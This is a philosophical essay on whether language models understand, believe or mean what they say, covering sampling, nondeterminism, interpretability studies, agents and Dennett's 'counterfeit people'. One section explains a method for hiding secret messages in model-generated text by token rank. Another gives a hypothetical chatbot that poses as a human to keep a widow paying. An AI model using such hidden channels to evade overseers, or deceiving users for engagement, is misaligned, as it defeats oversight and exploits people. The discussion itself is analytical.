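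This seems right as an argument about where to start, but behavioural evidence also has limits. A model keeping up a lie would presumably answer follow-up questions with more lies, and that is when we would most want to look inside it. But a method for detecting deception has to be checked against known cases, as a thermometer is checked against known temperatures. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't yet have examples in which we can be confident that a model was deliberately trying to mislead someone.

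## Does being a predictable computation disqualify a language model from understanding?

Someone could accept that attributing beliefs to a language model helps us predict its answers, and still say it understands nothing because it is only a computation. The brother in the argument over the lease thought this about his sister's chatbot. But it isn't obvious which part of a chatbot is determined, since it often gives different answers to the same question.

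### Scores and dice

The network itself involves no chance. It takes the text so far and computes a score for every token that could come next, using billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. A separate rule then picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and starts again.

The usual rule is to pick at random, with better odds for higher scores. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

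pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, cite an estimate that a temperature of 0.7 or 0.8 works best. Lower settings tend to give stilted text, and much higher ones give nonsense.

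The random numbers used to choose tokens are usually computed too. A generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and at temperature 1 the program picks the first token if the number is below about 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. The generator computes its whole series of numbers from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who records the seed can reproduce the same choices, so in principle the text is repeatable at any temperature.

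In practice, a model's output often varies even at temperature zero. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published a study of why. They gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (also reported in Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2026). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

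The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. According to the study, which Willison (2025) quotes, the order of the additions varies because the load on the server varies. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. Many engineers had assumed instead that the order varied because thousands of parallel calculations finish at slightly different times. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first, and everything after that may be different. The wording of an answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using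 the service.

When He and colleagues rewrote the operations so that the batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. According to Morph, this made the model about a third slower. The original, varying answers were also determined, since someone who knew what else the server was doing could have worked out every one.

### Could a dial switch understanding on?

If being determined ruled out understanding, a model running at temperature zero on the corrected software would understand nothing. But an engineer could remove that obstacle by raising the temperature to 1 and replacing the seed with a detector that measures radioactive decay. The network would still do the same calculation for the next token and produce the same scores. It is hard to believe that the model could gain an understanding of leases from a random choice made after that calculation is finished.

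Randomness can still affect how well the model does, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads next. If "yes" has the higher score but "no" is picked at random, the model may go on to defend the wrong answer. A nervous student who blurts out the wrong word in an oral exam may do the same. An examiner would have to ask more questions to find out what the student knows, but wouldn't conclude that understanding requires never making such a slip.

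Two recent papers give opposite reasons for distinguishing language models from human speakers. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) says the difference is that a model produces its output "deterministically", while Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to the random choice of tokens. They argue that a speaker chooses among different ways of saying the same thing, whereas the tokens a model might pick don't all lead to the same statement. This is a fair objection to a model that answers a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. It has less force when the possible answers are that Feynman was born in Queens and that he was born in New York City, since both are true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably still deny that the model understands if its temperature were set to zero, which removes the random choice, so their case has to rest on something else.

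### "It only predicts the next word"

People often support the brother's view by saying that a language model only predicts the next word. This claim is about what the model does, not whether anyone can predict the model. A weather forecaster makes predictions all day, but that doesn't make her own behavior any easier to predict. The loaded die from the start of the discussion is very predictable, but it doesn't predict anything.

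During the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting. A program shows it the beginning of a text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to raise that probability. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this that the finished model only predicts tokens. That conclusion overlooks the later training, in which companies use examples of good answers and people's rankings of the model's replies. After this training, the model's probabilities are no longer forecasts of what some existing text says. The conclusion also mistakes the goal of training for a full description of what training produced.

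The second mistake matters because a model can get better at predicting text by learning about its subject. A model could learn to predict the next token after "4,212 ÷ 12 =" by memorising this sum, but it will do much better on millions of sums it has never seen if it can divide. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) makes the same point about physics textbooks, whose next words are easier to predict for someone who knows some physics. The fact that a model was trained to predict text therefore doesn't settle whether it has learnt to divide or knows any physics.

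Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, discusses a broader version of the complaint, that a model is "just" multiplying matrices. He replies with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. For example, we can describe the purpose of our sense of temperature, the comparison it makes between signals from warm and cold sensors, or the nerves that carry those signals. Nobody thinks that describing the nerves makes the other two descriptions false. This version of the complaint repeats the displacement argument, and it would also rule out human beliefs once we had a complete description of the brain.

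Shevlin accepts part of the argument, because some of our psychological concepts depend on how a thing works inside. People with aphantasia report no mental images, yet they can often tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, and we accept that they do this without images. Similarly, knowing how a model works could give us good reason to deny that it feels nausea, which seems tied to a particular kind of body. Shevlin thinks belief and desire depend much less on any particular mechanism. Understanding probably falls in between, since Block's enormous table of replies suggests that at least one mechanism rules it out.

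### Rabbits, Othello and closed streets

Researchers can now partly check which mechanisms a model uses. In one early experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learnt to produce legal moves. They then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they edited that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's next moves mostly suited the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the editing shows the model was using the information the probes had found.

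In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced similar steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly available model. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features of its activity associated with "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". It still produced one token at a time, but the words in the middle of the line depended on a word that came later.

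Some researchers, however, think the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on taxi routes through Manhattan, and it gave almost perfect directions. But the map implied by its directions contained streets that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. A taxi driver who knows the city would take another route. The model's errors are a good reason to say that it didn't understand the street plan very well, and they would be an equally good reason if it had used a random process to choose its turns.

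The larger models of 2025 and 2026 can do things that would be very hard to explain by narrow rules alone. A version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same year, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported his shock that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem of his. Nobody could have stored those last two answers in advance. A new proof doesn't settle whether the model understood it, because a long blind search can also produce one. But applying what one knows to a new case is one of the main ways people show understanding, and critics can no longer say that language models never do it.

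Millière and Buckner still warn against taking success at face value, because models sometimes solve a problem and then fail when its wording changes. Students who have practised on old exam papers sometimes fail in the same way. In both cases, we have to vary the questions to find out what they have learnt.

### An agent that forgets

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires by an interpretationist standard like Dennett's, on which a system has them if they explain its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but think the evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions is inconclusive.

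The best behavioural evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Someone asks for a new feature, and the agent writes a plan, changes several files, runs the tests, and tries something else if a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent wants (tests that pass) and what it believes (that the error is in a certain file). Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution:

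- The user supplies the goals. But a builder who puts up a wall because a client asked for one still intends to build it. The builder also has goals that no client gave him, such as getting home for dinner, and it is much less clear that a coding agent has any.
- Agents usually start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Some patients with severe amnesia also forget a conversation within minutes, yet they have beliefs and intentions while it lasts. Many systems now store notes between sessions, so this difference may be shrinking.
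- A small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the last of these is potentially the most serious. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. This fits the earlier finding that one model can reach different conclusions about the same patient in two conversations. The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the model's behaviour. Such a goal could be stretched to fit anything, like the stone's goal of falling exactly as it falls. It is useful only if it leads to risky predictions, for example that the model will change its verdict on an essay when the user claims to have written it.

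Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we see a chatbot as playing a role. We can then predict what the character will say without assuming that anything believes it. Shevlin objects that an actor playing an angry king isn't angry, but intends to seem angry and has beliefs about how angry kings behave. If nothing behind the chatbot's character has beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why the character is so consistent. Training on human writing might explain the consistency of a short scene, but it seems less adequate for explaining how an agent reads an error message nobody has seen before and fixes the cause.

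Role-play does help explain chatbots' statements about themselves. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People often write such remarks, so we would expect a model trained on their text to produce them whether or not they were true. Children also learn from other people to say "I'm hungry", but they learn it while they are hungry, and parents can check by offering food. This difference is a good reason to trust a child's report more than a chatbot's, but it has nothing to do with determinism.

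### Which kind of bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's sentences mean anything at all. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Most sentences could mean several things. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
2. What the speaker intends settles which meaning a sentence has on a particular occasion.
3. Language models have no such intentions.
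4. So their sentences have no meaning.

They think a speaker means the animal by "bat" if she has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first explains why she said the word. She doesn't have to think "I hereby mean the animal". They also accept that people learn from chatbots. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that a bat can, you will assume the reply is about the animal and learn something true. But they think you supplied the meaning, as you would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence.

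The third premise rests partly on a mistake. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in every context, so nothing inside it could distinguish the two meanings, but this is true only of the initial list. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then revises the list using the surrounding words, so by the later layers "bat" has a different representation in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. If this difference explains what the model writes next, the model has much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. One could test this by editing one representation to resemble the other and checking whether the model's next sentence is about the other kind of bat.

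A deeper objection is that the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers shows that they stand for words, let alone for bats. But nerve impulses from the eye also look much like nerve impulses from the ear. A person's impulses are connected to bats mostly because bats helped cause them. Bats also helped cause the sentences that people wrote about them, and so helped shape the model, though by a much longer route. The route is shorter for models that take in pictures.

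Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If text in the two languages had the same statistics, a model would learn the same numbers from either, so they conclude that its output isn't sensitive to meaning. This would require a remarkable coincidence. English sentences about bats mention caves and dusk because of how bats live, so the things English* describes would have to be related to one another in almost exactly the same way as the things English describes. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that people would be no more sensitive to such a change.

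Their argument would apply equally to a machine that used real dice, or to a person who recited sentences in a language he didn't know. And even if a chatbot's sentences meant nothing, it wouldn't follow that the chatbot understood nothing, since a person who can't speak may understand a lease perfectly.

### A secret in the ranking

A method for hiding messages gives Hattiangadi and Schoubye some support. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), Antonio Norelli and Michael Bronstein start with a secret message and use a language model to find how highly it ranks each token of the message as a continuation of what came before. Suppose the ranks are 8, 1 and 3. They then have the model write about something harmless, such as a restaurant, but instead of throwing dice they always take the token with the next rank on the list: the eighth most likely, then the most likely,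 then the third. Anyone with the same model and the same prompt can read the ranks off the restaurant review and recover the secret. (Rounding differences like those that produced 80 answers about Feynman could spoil this, because the receiver has to get the same ranking.)

The word "soup" may be in the review only because encoding the secret required the token ranked third, even though the review reads as if somebody wanted to praise the soup. Readers therefore can't tell from a coherent text that anyone meant what it says.

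People can hide messages too. A prisoner might write home about the weather so that the first letters of his lines spell out a request for help. He is still telling his family that it rained, and he probably chose the weather because he could write about it truthfully. But nobody checks whether the soup in the hidden review was good.

In ordinary use, though, a random draw chooses among the same ranked tokens, and the network produces the ranking in the same way. If the network contributes any understanding to an ordinary answer, it also contributes some to the review. The review is less trustworthy because the secret often forces the program to choose tokens that the network ranked low. If the woman's chatbot had hidden a message in its explanation of her lease, it might have told her that she would lose her deposit just because the hidden message required those words. We would then have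 to ask whether a different clause would have changed the explanation, as we did with the father and the judge at the piano competition.

### Speech that nothing triggers

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* argues that language models fail a test Descartes proposed in 1637, even though they seem to pass it. Descartes thought a machine might utter words when something touched it, but could never arrange them to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. According to the paper, Descartes and his modern follower Noam Chomsky had more in mind than fitting replies. On this view, human speech is creative because it suits the situation without being determined by any stimulus. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by stimuli, Chomsky objected that somebody looking at a painting might say "Dutch", but might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper,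 so we can identify the supposed stimulus only after the person has spoken.

A language model, by contrast, produces text when it receives an input and otherwise does nothing. People have also trained it to produce output that suits their purposes. The paper therefore calls models productive but not creative, where "productive" means that they can combine words in endless new ways.

This comparison confuses two questions. The input explains why the model responds at all, but Chomsky was asking about what a person says. If you show a painting to a model that accepts pictures and ask for a comment, it might mention the Dutch or the wallpaper, as a person might, and knowing that it received a picture won't tell you which. People are often predictable too if we ask only whether they will respond. Almost everyone who hears "What's your name?" at a party answers.

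The paper concedes that scientists may one day explain ordinary speech, and claims only that we have no reason now to think that anything determines it. But Turing pointed out that failing to find laws of behaviour doesn't show that there are none. People's brains also receive input constantly from their senses and bodies, and nobody has heard what a person would say without ever having received any stimulus.

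The author considers giving an agent a random starting point, and replies that random action isn't creative unless it is also intentional and appropriate. That is correct, and Hobart made the same point about the demon. Another possible exception is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where agents wrote over 120,000 posts within days and discussed founding a religion. The author replies that people had to register and direct the agents, and that a timer regularly prompted the agents to take part.

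People and AI agents do differ here, though "stimulus-free" is a poor name for the difference. People start conversations about things that matter to them, and sometimes refuse to talk about what others want to discuss. Most agents get their projects from somebody else and stop when they have finished. This is evidence about their independence rather than their understanding. The paper makes the same distinction about the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which it would still call unfree even if the model knew that the disproof was correct. Similarly, an accountant who does only what clients ask may lack initiative but can still understand their accounts.

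### Counterfeit people

Dennett defended the intentional stance for fifty years, but near the end of his life he warned that it could leave people open to manipulation. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic, he called AI systems that pass for human "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He thought people would find it almost impossible not to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and that whoever controlled such systems could exploit this. He compared making counterfeit people to forging money and wanted severe penalties for it. He also wanted AI systems to carry a hidden mark, like those on banknotes, to expose the fakes.

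His worry about how easily people take the stance seems justified. Shevlin describes a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. About a third of them had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

The warning seems to conflict with Dennett's own account of belief, though. If being a believer just means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, a chatbot that is predictable in this way is a real believer, and it isn't clear what would be counterfeit about it.

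Part of the answer is that Dennett never thought every believer was a person. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) he said that persons must also be able to treat others as having beliefs, use language and be conscious of themselves. Chatbots use language, and they may meet some version of the other conditions, so this answer may not last. He gave a better one in a 2019 essay, where he said that robots, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. A person who breaks a promise can lose friends, money or freedom. A company can delete a chatbot's character or run a thousand copies of it, and the character has little to lose. Again, this difference between people and chatbots doesn't depend on whether either is determined.

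The forged banknote suggests another answer. Its paper and ink are real, but the claim that a bank issued it is false. Suppose a widow has been writing for months to "Tom", who says he is a retired vet, shares her love of gardening and hopes to visit in the spring. Tom is a chatbot, and the company that runs it has trained it to keep people paying for messages. If she takes the intentional stance towards Tom the vet, she will correctly predict that he will ask about her roses, but wrongly predict that he will visit. Someone who attributes to the chatbot the goal of keeping the conversation going would predict both the question about the roses and the excuse for not visiting.

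By Dennett's own criterion, then, the widow is mistaken. She is right that something here can be predicted from its goals, but she is wrong about what those goals are and who has them. His criterion supports his warning in cases like this one, because failed predictions reveal the deception. It would offer less support in the case of a chatbot whose character really did guide everything it did and that told her from the start it was a machine.
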